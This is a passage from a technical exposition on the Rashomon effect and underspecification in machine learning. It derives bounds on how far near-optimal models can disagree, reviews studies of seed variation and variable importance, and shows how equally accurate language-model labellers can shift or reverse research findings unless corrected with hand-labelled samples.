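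where the analyst chooses the margin $\varepsilon$. Fisher and colleagues suggest thinking of it as the models that different analysts might reach by measuring, processing or filtering the data differently. The conclusions that remain open after a near-tie are then the values that the target takes across the set.

### What a near-tie guarantees

Suppose the score is the mean squared error. The best predictor of $Y$ from the inputs $X$ is the conditional average $f^*(x) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$. For any other predictor $f$,

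$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-f)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(Y-f^*)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(Y-f^*)(f^*-f)] + \mathbb{E}[(f^*-f)^2].$$

The middle term is zero, because $Y - f^*$ averages zero at every value of $X$. Writing $\|g\|$ for the root mean square $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[g^2]}$, this leaves

$$L(f) - L(f^*) = \|f - f^*\|^2.$$

The excess loss of a model is therefore its squared distance from the best predictor. If $f$ and $g$ both have an excess loss of at most $\varepsilon$, each lies within $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of $f^*$, so

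$$\|f - g\| \le 2\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

The same result holds for linear models if $f^*$ is the best linear model. The guarantee improves slowly as the excess loss falls because it depends on the square root of that loss. An excess loss of 0.01 allows a root-mean-square difference of 0.2 between two models' predictions, and an excess loss of 0.0001 allows a difference of 0.02.

The guarantee requires both pipelines to be close to the best predictor, not just tied with each other. In the running example, the $X_1$ and $X_2$ pipelines tie, but each has an excess loss of 1/3 over the model with both variables, which allows a distance of up to 1.15 between them. The actual distance is 1, as large as the typical size of the predictions.

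Any average of predictions over many cases must be nearly the same for all models near the optimum. The mean prediction over the whole population can differ by at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For a subgroup that makes up a share $p$ of the population, the limit is $2\sqrt{\varepsilon/p}$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is 0.2 for the whole population but 2 for a subgroup of 1%, so a near-tie does little to limit differences in the mean prediction for small groups.

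There is no such limit for derivatives. Adding the ripple $0.1\sin(100x)$ to a good model of one variable $x$ changes the loss by only about 0.005 if $x$ varies smoothly over a wide enough range. But the ripple changes the slope by as much as 10 in either direction, depending on the point, so a researcher who reads the slope as the local effect of $x$ could draw very different conclusions from the two models. Smoothness assumptions exclude ripples like this one, but coefficients can vary widely even among straight-line models.

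### Two correlated features

Suppose two features, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.99. They might be the activity of two neighbouring brain regions. The outcome is

$$Y = 0.5 Z_1 + 0.5 Z_2 + N(0,1).$$

The best model has coefficients (0.5, 0.5), a mean squared error of 1 and an $R^2$ of 0.499. If a model's coefficients differ from these by $d_1$ and $d_2$, its excess loss is

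$$d_1^2 + d_2^2 + 2(0.99)\,d_1 d_2.$$

Raising one coefficient by $t$ and lowering the other by $t$ increases the loss by $2t^2(1-0.99) = 0.02t^2$. If the excess loss can be at most $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $t$ can be as large as 0.71, so the models with coefficients (1.21, −0.21) and (−0.21, 1.21) are both in the Rashomon set. By symmetry they have the same $R^2$, about 0.494. An analyst using the first model would report that the first region raises the outcome and the second lowers it, while an analyst using the second model would report the reverse. The two models' predictions differ by 0.2, the most that the bound allows.

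The data determine the sum of the coefficients much more precisely. Raising both coefficients by $t$ increases the error by $2t^2(1+0.99) = 3.98t^2$, so $t$ can be at most 0.05, and the sum stays between 0.90 and 1.10 across the set. Both analysts would correctly predict what happens when the two regions become more active together. The data contain little information about either region alone, because the difference $Z_1 - Z_2$ has a variance of only 0.02.

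Unlike in the reversed chain, a better score does help here:

| Excess loss allowed | $R^2$ at the edge of the set | Range of each coefficient | Range of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4937 | −0.21 to 1.21 | 0.90 to 1.10 |
| 0.0025 | 0.4975 | 0.15 to 0.85 | 0.95 to 1.05 |
| 0.0004 | 0.4985 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| 0 | 0.4987 | 0.5 | 1 |

Once the excess loss falls below about 0.005, both coefficients must be positive. That corresponds to an $R^2$ within 0.0025 of the best, a difference most researchers would ignore. Such a gap would reach two standard errors only with about 3,200 test cases. The analyst also has to know the best attainable score, since an $R^2$ of 0.494 alone doesn't show whether the best is 0.499 or 0.6.

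A larger sample also helps. With 100 observations, each estimated coefficient has a standard error of about 0.71 and is negative about one time in four. With 10,000, the standard error is 0.07. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, infers from the Rashomon effect that statisticians could not determine which model generated the data. In this example, that is true with 100 observations but not with 10,000. In the reversed chain, it is true at any sample size.

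Breiman suggested averaging many competing models. Averaging (1.21, −0.21) and (−0.21, 1.21) gives exactly the correct weights, (0.5, 0.5), because their errors cancel. If every pipeline had dropped $Z_2$, every model would give $Z_1$ a weight of 0.995, so the average weight would also be 0.995.

Searches for near-optimal models can reveal substitutions of this kind. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) describes a pool of 1,000 near-optimal models, each using ten features, for a simulated data set with 1,000 features and a correlation setting of 0.9. Feature 599 appeared in place of feature 600 with similar importance, which suggests the two are almost interchangeable as predictors.

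### A range of importances

Researchers who use more complex models often report the importance of each variable instead of a coefficient. Fisher and colleagues define the reliance of a model on a variable as a ratio of losses. The numerator is the loss after replacing each case's value of the variable with the value from another random case, and the denominator is the ordinary loss:

$$MR(f) = \frac{L_{\text{switched}}(f)}{L(f)}.$$

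A reliance of 1 means that the model gains nothing from the variable, and a reliance of 2 means that scrambling the variable doubles the loss. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance in the Rashomon set:

$$\left[\min_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)} MR(f),\ \max_{f \in \mathcal{R}(\varepsilon)} MR(f)\right].$$

If the upper end of the range of importance is low, no good model in the class relies much on the variable. If the lower end is high, every good model relies on it. When the range is wide, the importance from a single model mainly reflects which model the analyst happened to fit.

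In the example with two correlated features, the best model's reliance on $Z_1$ is 1.5. Across the Rashomon set with $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the range is 1.0 to 3.9, since some good models ignore $Z_1$ and others depend on it heavily. The range for $Z_2$ is the same. But scrambling both features together gives a range of 2.8 to 3.2, so every good model relies on the pair. Fisher and colleagues' definition allows such groups, and when features are correlated, the group is often more informative than the individual features.

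The range depends on the class of models and on $\varepsilon$, but not on the fitting algorithm. It also has sampling error. Fisher and colleagues proved bounds for finite samples, but these are too wide to be useful as confidence intervals, so they used the bootstrap in applications. One application was to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. They could not inspect the formula, so they computed the range over models that predict the score well. They concluded that race, sex and variables that stand in for them are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This inference assumes that at least one of the well-performing models relies on these variables as much as COMPAS does.

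*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) shows that relying on one model can be misleading. It compares the variable ranking from the single best decision tree with the ranking from 10,000 near-optimal trees, using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. $\tau$ was 0.71 on a diabetes data set, 0.02 on one called "anneal" and −0.22 on a banking data set. With the best 100 trees instead of one, it rose to 0.89, 0.59 and 0.64, so a moderate number of good models can recover much of the larger set's ranking.

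All these rankings depend on which variables the data include. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026) introduces UNIVERSE, a method that extends the approach to missing variables. Suppose a bank predicts loan repayment without knowing applicants' incomes. For applicants at each income level $u$, some rule $f_u$ best predicts repayment from the recorded variables. The analyst assumes that every $f_u$ would have a loss of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{unobs}}$ across all applicants. Every $f_u$ then belongs to the set of models that meet this bound, which the analyst can estimate without income data.

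Donnelly and colleagues measure importance as a difference in loss, so zero means no reliance. Their interval for the importance of variable $j$ in the full model, including income, is

$$\left[\min_f \hat\Phi_j(f) - \tau_j - \alpha,\ \ \max_f \hat\Phi_j(f) + \tau_j + \alpha\right].$$

Here $\hat\Phi_j(f)$ is the estimated importance in model $f$, and the minimum and maximum are taken over the enlarged set, with a further allowance for sampling error and for the penalty on complex models. The term $\alpha$ covers error in estimating the importances, and $\tau_j$ allows for differences in a rule's importance between people at its own income level and everyone else.

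The method was tested on four data sets, covering reoffending, college dropout, credit and wine quality. Each data set was split in two, the halves were labelled with different decision trees, and the record of which half each case came from was hidden. The intervals contained the true importance at least 80% of the time, as intended. However, the tests used the true values of $\varepsilon_{\text{unobs}}$ and $\tau_j$, which an analyst with real data would have to guess.

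In real credit data, every near-optimal model relied on the External Risk Estimate, a score that banks often buy from outside agencies. The best model was 71% accurate. But if the rules at each level of a missing variable might be only 68% accurate, the interval for reliance on the score includes zero, even with $\tau_j = 0$. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that other features could easily replace the score. The calculation shows only that the data are compatible with such a feature; it doesn't identify one.

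Importance in UNIVERSE also does not imply a causal effect. In the original chain, every model close enough to the best relies on $X_2$, which has no effect on $Y$.

### Ties on a finite test set

Researchers estimate scores from a limited number of test cases, so they also need to know which differences they could have detected. Suppose two classifiers label the same $n$ cases. Let $b$ be the share that only the first gets right and $c$ the share that only the second gets right. The difference in accuracy is $b - c$, and its standard error is

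$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Whenever two classifiers disagree on a case, at least one of them is wrong. If both have accuracy $a$, they can therefore disagree on at most $2(1-a)$ of cases, and they reach this limit when they never err on the same case. For example, two classifiers with 90% accuracy can disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of cases. The same bound applies to two language models that tie on a benchmark.

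More disagreement also makes a difference in accuracy harder to detect. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 percentage points if two nearly tied classifiers differ in correctness on 2% of cases, and 1.4 points if they differ on 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true one-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 1,600 cases at the 2% rate and 15,700 at the 20% rate. With the 53 participants in Fang and colleagues' study of depression, a 20% rate would give a standard error of six points.

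When a difference is not statistically significant, the pipelines may be almost equally accurate, or the test set may be too small to detect a difference. To show that they are almost equal, a researcher has to state how large a difference would matter and check that the whole confidence interval lies below it.

Even a very large test set leaves out one source of variation. Most machine-learning methods involve random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, and training again with another seed gives a different model. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, add this variation to the standard error for scores that are averages over cases:

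$$SE^2 = \frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2 r s_A s_B}{n} + \delta_A^2 + \delta_B^2.$$

The first term is the usual sampling error for two methods tested on the same cases, where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of the scores across cases and $r$ is their correlation. The second and third terms are the variances between seeds, which do not shrink as $n$ grows. In medical imaging, Sanchez and colleagues took a standard deviation of one percentage point between seeds as typical. The standard error is then 1.4 points even with unlimited test cases. If one method leads by a point, there is about a 24% chance that the other is better on average.

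Their figure of one point comes from studies with at most a few hundred test cases, and they expect less variation with more cases. But variation between seeds can also exceed sampling error. For a language model tested on 1,000 items, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a sampling error of ±3.4 points and training variation roughly twice as large. The extra terms matter when comparing methods. If a clinic only needs to choose between two trained models, the ordinary paired standard error is enough.

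### Training the same model again

Varying the random seed is a clean way to test how much models with the same score can differ, because there is no scientific reason to prefer one seed to another. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the seed, confirmed that the scores matched, and then ran "stress tests" on data that differed from the training data.

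Their best-known experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model already trained on 300 million images, varying the seed and how they set the starting weights. They then stress-tested the models on ImageNet test photographs distorted at the strongest level and on ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual settings.

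| Test set | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images at most weakly predicted accuracy on distorted ones. Even on ImageNet, two ResNet-50 copies gave different labels to 16% of images on average, and two BiT copies to 6.4%. These figures are well below the upper limits of 48% and 28% from the formula $2(1-a)$. On ObjectNet, average disagreement rose to 51% for ResNet-50 and 25% for BiT.

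This can happen with the correlated features. In a new population where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are uncorrelated, the model with coefficients (0.5, 0.5) still has an error of 1. The errors of the two rival models rise from 1.01 to 2 because the difference between the features, which hardly varied before, now varies much more.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in genetics, where neighbouring variants are often almost perfectly correlated. Analysts commonly group such variants and keep one from each group. By varying which ones they kept, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 models of eye pressure from British data. The models had similar errors on new British participants, but their errors varied far more on participants from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of errors was only 0.135, so a model's error on British participants poorly predicted how well it would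 transfer.

In their epidemic model, parameter values that fit early case counts equally well can give very different forecasts. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal this rate but not the separate values of $\beta$ and $D$. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 5$ and $\beta = 0.15$ with $D = 20$ both give growth of 0.1 per day. But in the standard model, infections peak at about 6% of the population in the first case and 30% in the second. Later data or independent evidence on how long patients stay infectious would distinguish the two cases.

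D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 versions of a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records, using five random seeds for each of three network designs. The versions scored between 34.6 and 36.6, a narrow range, on a measure that rises as a model finds more true cases with fewer false alarms. The team then shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant. These changes disturb clues from hospital routine, such as when doctors order tests, more than clues from the patient's physiology. Two versions that differed only in their seeds were affected to very different degrees, and most of the decisions that changed in one were not the same as those that changed in the other. Whether the model mainly detects illness or hospital routine thus depended partly on the seed.

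Some stress tests gave less clear results. For a model that classifies skin conditions, the team tested whether accuracy within each of four skin types varied between seeds by more than chance would explain. Only one type showed signs of this ($p = 0.03$), and they call the analysis exploratory. But they mostly varied only the seed, so they probably underestimated how much a full set of reasonable choices would matter.

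They also distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the score and the goal. Arjovsky and colleagues' example with $\sigma^2 = 10$ shows such a conflict, since choosing the cause means accepting a worse score. In an underspecified problem, a suitable model may be among the best-scoring ones, and selecting it need not reduce accuracy.

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, used records of 85,432 prostate cancer patients to predict survival ten years after treatment. In their unconstrained model, predicted survival sometimes improved as the cancer stage or another risk marker rose. They surveyed five clinicians and then trained a second model in which nine features, such as age and tumour stage, could only lower predicted survival as they increased. Both models had an AUC of 0.77, but the curves relating these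 features to survival differed substantially. The gap between the models' predictions shrank as the training set grew to a few thousand patients, then levelled off instead of disappearing. Equal scores do not show that the constrained curves are correct, so the case for them rests on the clinicians' knowledge.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, deliberately searched for such alternatives by training several models together and penalising them for responding to the same image features. Three of the resulting models gave identical answers to most questions about pictures but relied on different parts of the pictures. Ordinary retraining can also change explanations. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, trained 100 tree-based models to predict a car's actions from the surrounding traffic. All performed within 2% of one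 another, but they differed significantly in which features of a scene explained the action.

The problem has persisted in newer and larger models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech-recognition model with two billion parameters to 460 hours of audiobook recordings six times, each with a different random seed. On new audiobook recordings, the share of words the six models got wrong differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers, it differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model with the best audiobook score did worst. With three seeds and a version four times as large, the ranges were 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

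Ginjala and colleagues studied the gap in error rates between demographic groups. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, the error rate varied by 4.68 points across the six seeds, while the usual confidence interval from a single model was 1.76 points wide. They estimate that when two systems are each trained once, a change of seed alone could explain a difference of up to 0.30 in the main measure of the ethnic gap. This threshold is approximate because it comes from only six seeds.

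More data reduced the problem only in some cases. Going from 100 to 460 hours of the same clean recordings multiplied the variation between seeds by 1.37. At 460 hours, seeds mattered more than audio compression, the design choice under study, in 23 of 30 comparisons. After Ginjala and colleagues added 500 hours of more varied recordings, that number fell to six. This fits the correlated-features example, where data in which the two features vary separately would narrow the coefficients much faster than more data of the same kind. But the experiment meant to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity was too small to give a clear answer.

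## How can two equally accurate measuring models give different findings?

Researchers have trained models on processed data and drawn conclusions from the models' predictions, coefficients or explanations. Many studies now use a model at an earlier stage, to produce the data. For example, a language model labels thousands of tweets or medical notes, and researchers analyse the labels as if people had assigned them. The usual proxy metric for such a measuring model is its accuracy on texts that people have labelled. But the target is often a comparison, such as the difference between a treated group and a control group.

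### How far errors can move a comparison

Suppose the two groups are equal in size and the question is how much more common some feature is in the treated group. In group $t$ (1 for treated, 0 for control), let $p_t$ be the true share of texts with the feature. Let $a_t$ be the share that the model wrongly labels as having it, and $b_t$ the share that it wrongly labels as lacking it. The model then reports a share of $p_t + a_t - b_t$, and the bias in the difference between the groups is

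$$(a_1 - b_1) - (a_0 - b_0).$$

The overall error rate $e$ is the average of the two groups' error rates, so $a_1 + b_1 + a_0 + b_0 = 2e$. The bias can't be larger than this sum in either direction:

$$|\text{bias}| \le 2e.$$

A model with 94% accuracy can therefore bias the difference by up to 12 percentage points. The bias reaches this limit when all the errors shift the difference in the same direction, for example when every error in the treated group is a false positive and every error in the control group is a false negative. Two such models biased in opposite directions can differ by 24 points. If the groups are unequal, the limit is $e$ divided by the smaller group's share of the texts, since all the errors may fall in that group. If the treated group is 10% of the texts, a model with 94% accuracy could in principle be off by 60 points.

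In the following example, the feature is present in 50% of treated texts and 45% of control texts. All three models are 94% accurate.

| | Treated | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 50% | 45% | 5 points |
| Model A: flips 6% of labels at random | 50% | 45.6% | 4.4 points |
| Model B: false positives in treated, false negatives in control | 56% | 39% | 17 points |
| Model C: false negatives in treated, false positives in control | 44% | 51% | −7 points |

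Model A shrinks the effect because its error rates are the same in both groups. Suppose a model flags a share $s$ of the texts that have the feature and a share $f$ of those that don't, in both groups. It reports $f + (s-f)p_t$ for a group $t$ whose true share is $p_t$. Subtracting one group's result from the other's cancels the first $f$ and leaves $(s-f)$ times the true difference. For model A, this factor is $0.94 - 0.06 = 0.88$. Such errors can't reverse an effect unless the model is more likely to flag a text without the feature than one with it. When $s$ or $f$ differs between the groups, as in models B and C, the errors can enlarge, hide or reverse the effect. Labelling more texts with the same model would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value.

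*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated this with 10,000 patient records. Half the patients took a new antibiotic, and three artificial annotators recorded whether each patient had an adverse event. The drug's true effect was 1.0 on the log-odds scale that logistic regression uses.

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
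| Misses 25% of events in treated patients, 1% in the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of events in treated patients, 30% in the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

Two of the three annotators tied on accuracy, but the second made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous. The least accurate annotator came closest to the truth. In the simulated population, about 50% of treated patients and 30% of untreated patients have an event. The second annotator would record about 37.5% and 30%, which reduces the difference from 20 points to 8. That bias of 12 points is nearly the largest possible with an error rate of 6.4%. Yang and Wang chose the error rates, so the simulation shows that equally accurate annotators can give different findings, but not how often they do.

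### Do real models make different errors?

Yang and Wang first compared models' answers on two multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions from 14 disciplines, and GPQA has 448 expert-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Pairs of models with similar accuracy gave different answers to 16–66% of the MMLU-Pro questions and 17–65% of the GPQA questions. Among models with more than 60% accuracy, the ranges were 16–38% on MMLU-Pro and 17–32% on GPQA. Yang and Wang ran the models with fixed prompts and no random sampling, so random variation between runs would not explain the differences.

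These figures include questions that both models got wrong in different ways, so they overstate how much the models differ in which questions they get right. Disagreement also cannot exceed $2(1-a)$, a limit that falls as accuracy $a$ rises.

They then repeated two published studies with labels from eight language models. The first was a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in 30 US schools. Trained graders had scored the pupils' argumentative essays, and their scores gave an effect size of 0.44 for social studies essays. The language models scored the same essays with the same rubric. All eight sets of scores gave a positive and statistically significant effect, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 with Olmo-3-7B to 0.35 with Gemma-3-27B, which is 84% larger. For science essays, they ranged from 0.11 to 0.22.

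Agreement with the human graders did not predict which model would come closest to the original result. Gpt-oss-120B's scores had the highest correlation with the graders' scores, 0.73, but gave a modest effect. Gemma-3-27B gave the largest effect, with a correlation of only 0.65. If the models had differed from the graders only by random noise, the model with the highest correlation should have preserved most of the effect.

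In the second study, Rozenas and Stukal argued that Russia's largest state-owned television network credits Russian officials with good economic news and blames outside forces for bad economic news. With labels from crowdworkers, officials were about 24 percentage points more likely to be presented as the cause of good news than of bad. Labels from Gpt-oss-20B and Gpt-oss-120B also produced a positive and significant difference, but labels from Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B reversed the sign.

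Yang and Wang do not show that the eight models were equally accurate on this task, so the reversal is not evidence about models that tie on it. Gemma-3-27B and Gpt-oss-120B disagreed on 50% of the news fragments, so their error rates must add up to at least 50%, and the eight models can't all have been accurate. The study does show that a researcher who picks a model for its general reputation may get a result of either sign. The models in the literacy trial were closer to a tie, and they gave effects of different sizes but in the same direction.

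### How often does the conclusion change?

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, studied the problem on a much larger scale. They collected 37 labelling tasks, such as classifying the ideology of party manifestos, from 21 datasets and had 18 language models label the texts with several prompts each. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. For each hypothesis, they compared a logistic regression on the models' labels with one on human labels.

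With labels from GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, 26% of the differences that were not significant with human labels became significant. Of the differences that were significant with human labels, 32% lost significance and 4% became significant in the opposite direction. The overall rate of wrong conclusions was 31%, giving equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant result from human labels. For the smallest models, the rate was 50%, hardly better than the 53% from random labels. Even when a model's labels produced the right effect, the estimated effect size was off by 41% to 77% on average, depending on the model.

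They also found that for 94% of the hypotheses without a significant effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one, and that 68% of the real effects were reversed by at least one combination. These figures show how often someone who wants a particular result could get it by choosing the model and prompt. They are less informative about honest researchers, because each task had about 100 combinations and a single unusual one was enough to count.

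More accurate models tend to produce fewer wrong conclusions, but the relationship is weak. The accuracy measure was the F1 score, which is high when a model finds most of the cases in a category and few of its flags are wrong. Within tasks, the correlation between F1 and the rate of wrong conclusions ranged from −0.02 to −0.46. A regression explained 15% of the variation in errors, and F1 accounted for about 8% of that, or roughly 1% of the total. On one task, some model and prompt combinations had an F1 of 93% and still led to the wrong conclusion for half of the hypotheses. Errors were most common when the p-value was close to the significance threshold of 0.05.

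Part of this rate reflects the definition of an error. If the p-value is 0.04 with human labels and 0.06 with a model's labels, the model's result counts as a wrong conclusion, even though the two estimates may be almost the same. The human result is also an estimate, but Baumann and colleagues report that their risk figures remain largely stable when they allow for this. Reversed signs are harder to dismiss, and their rate was 4–6% with large models and up to 16% with the smallest ones.

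### Do newer models have the same problem?

The models that Yang and Wang name in their two case studies, and those that Baumann and colleagues tested, date from 2024 and 2025. Studies with later models have found similar problems. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 4, label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs. The designs varied in ways that researchers rarely give much thought, such as whether the model received tweets one at a time or in batches of six. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, although repeated runs of the same model and design gave nearly the same labels. GPT-5.4 averaged 18.6% and the older GPT-4o-mini 39.8%.

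Reiter and colleagues did not select models that tie on accuracy. They also point out that model errors may affect comparisons between groups less than overall rates. If a model overstates hate speech by the same amount in both groups, the excess cancels in the formula for the bias. A model can also get the overall rate right but the comparison between groups wrong. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) found that Zephyr, a small open model, matched the human rate of hate speech exactly because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Those errors might not cancel within each group.

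In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026) examined which texts models mislabel. On tweets by members of the US Congress, GPT-5.5-mini mislabelled 16% of the civil tweets and 47% of the uncivil ones. Gemma 4 mislabelled fewer uncivil tweets but more civil ones, so a study of incivility would get a different measure from each model. Across three datasets, the researchers found that the choice of measuring model can change the sign of a regression coefficient.

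Combining models by majority vote helps only when their errors differ. In the same data, the errors of any two language models overlapped by 52% on average, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. All five language models mislabelled 10% of the tweets. RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model trained on hand-labelled tweets, got most of these right, but the five language models would still have outvoted it.

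*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) provides the clearest recent case of errors linked to the comparison. Yue and Vance asked whether online discussions become more toxic as replies go deeper, using 1.25 million news comments that crowdworkers had rated. With the crowdworkers' labels, the share of toxic comments fell by 0.12 percentage points per level of reply. With labels from Claude Haiku 5.5, it rose by 0.93 points per level, and it also rose with labels from Claude Sonnet 5.5 on a 5% sample.

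Yue and Vance traced most of the false trend to the word "you". Haiku flagged as toxic 12% of the non-toxic comments that did not contain "you" (or a related form such as "your") and 51% of those with four or more. Deeper replies address other people more often, so the false positives rose with depth. When Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person and had Haiku label the comments again, two thirds of the distortion disappeared. Telling Haiku that addressing someone is not in itself toxic made the distortion larger, and so did letting it reason at length before answering.

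Closer agreement with the crowd's labels did not guarantee a trend closer to the crowd's. When both models flagged as many comments as the crowd did, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.31 for Haiku and 0.26 for Gemma 3. Yet toxicity rose with depth under Haiku's labels, while it fell under both Gemma 3's and the crowd's. The paper proves that even a model with a kappa of 0.9 could produce any trend from −1.30 to +1.65 points per level.

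### Correcting the labels with a hand-labelled sample

A researcher who knew $a_t - b_t$ in each group could subtract the bias, and people can estimate it by labelling a random sample of the texts. This is the idea behind prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning, which *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) attributes to Angelopoulos and colleagues and to Egami and colleagues respectively. Let $\hat Y_i$ be the model's label for text $i$ and $Y_i$ the label that a person would give. With $N$ texts and a random sample of $n$ hand-labelled ones, the simplest prediction-powered estimate of an average is

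$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat Y_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{sample}} (Y_j - \hat Y_j).$$

The first term is the average of the model's labels, and the second estimates how far that average is off.

Design-based supervised learning applies the correction to each text, so that researchers can use the result in a regression. In its simplest form, it replaces the model's label with

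$$\tilde Y_i = \hat Y_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - \hat Y_i),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability that text $i$ enters the hand-labelled sample, and $R_i$ is 1 if it does and 0 if not. Suppose one text in ten enters the sample. If the model labels a sampled text 1 and a person labels it 0, the corrected value is $1 + 10(0-1) = -9$. That looks odd for a yes-or-no label, but the text also stands in for nine others that nobody checked. Over repeated random samples, $R_i/\pi_i$ averages 1, so $\tilde Y_i$ averages $Y_i$ however poor the model is. A linear regression on the corrected values therefore gives, on average, the same coefficients as a regression on human labels for every text.

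Model B reported shares of 56% in the treated group and 39% in the control group. If each group has 5,000 texts and people label 500 at random from each, they might find 31 false positives (6.2%) in the treated sample and 28 false negatives (5.6%) in the control sample. The corrected shares would be $56 - 6.2 = 49.8\%$ and $39 + 5.6 = 44.6\%$, a difference of 5.2 points, compared with a true difference of 5. Model C's errors are also about 6 points but have the opposite signs, so correcting it with a sample of the same size would give roughly the same difference, and the two models would no longer disagree by more than sampling error.

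The uncorrected difference of 17 points has a 95% margin of error of ±1.9 points, which is far too narrow. The correction widens the margin to ±3.4 points. The 1,000 hand labels alone would give ±6.2, so the model's labels still improve precision. Without them, a study would need about 3,300 hand labels to reach ±3.4.

The gain in precision depends on the model's accuracy. If half of the texts have the feature and the model mislabels a quarter of all texts, with as many false positives as false negatives, the corrected estimate is no more precise than one from the hand labels alone. Later versions of these methods estimate how much weight to give the model's labels. Two models with the same accuracy can differ in how much precision they add. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recover much of the lost precision by combining several models before the correction.

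Baumann and colleagues found that design-based supervised learning and a related method greatly reduced false positives but raised the share of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply mixing human and model labels. When 1,000 hand labels were available, using them alone gave the lowest rate of wrong conclusions, about 20%. This result seems to differ from the example with model B because models scored much lower than 94% on some of the tasks, and inaccurate labels add little precision.

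Researchers must draw the hand-labelled sample at random from the texts they are studying, with a known probability above zero for every text. They may oversample difficult texts if they record the probabilities, but they can't simply choose convenient or interesting ones. The sample must also include enough of the texts that most affect the result. In Yue and Vance's simulations, some trends depended heavily on a few comments in short threads, which a uniform sample rarely included. For the worst combination of model, dataset and trend, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 55% of the time with a tuned version of prediction-powered inference and 79% of the time with design-based supervised learning. Yue and Vance's method devotes more of the hand-labelling to such comments, and its intervals had the intended coverage with 250 or more labels.

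Finally, the correction moves the estimate towards the answer human raters would have given, which is not always correct. When Reiter and colleagues reanalysed human ratings of their tweets, the share rated as hate speech varied across five versions of the rating task, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. Collecting more ratings with only one version would not reveal this variation.

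### Measurement stability

Sometimes there is no trusted reference at all, as when a model estimates a latent trait that nobody can observe. Researchers can then still check whether different models agree. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, defines measurement stability as agreement among admissible learned instruments about the value of the same quantity in the same case. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are two such instruments, and $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the steps that turn an observation $o$ into their inputs, the measurement is stable when

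$$m_1(\phi_1(o), c) \approx m_2(\phi_2(o), c)$$

for every pair of admissible instruments, every observation and every context $c$ in which the quantity keeps its meaning. The sign $\approx$ allows for differences of scale, such as Celsius and Fahrenheit.

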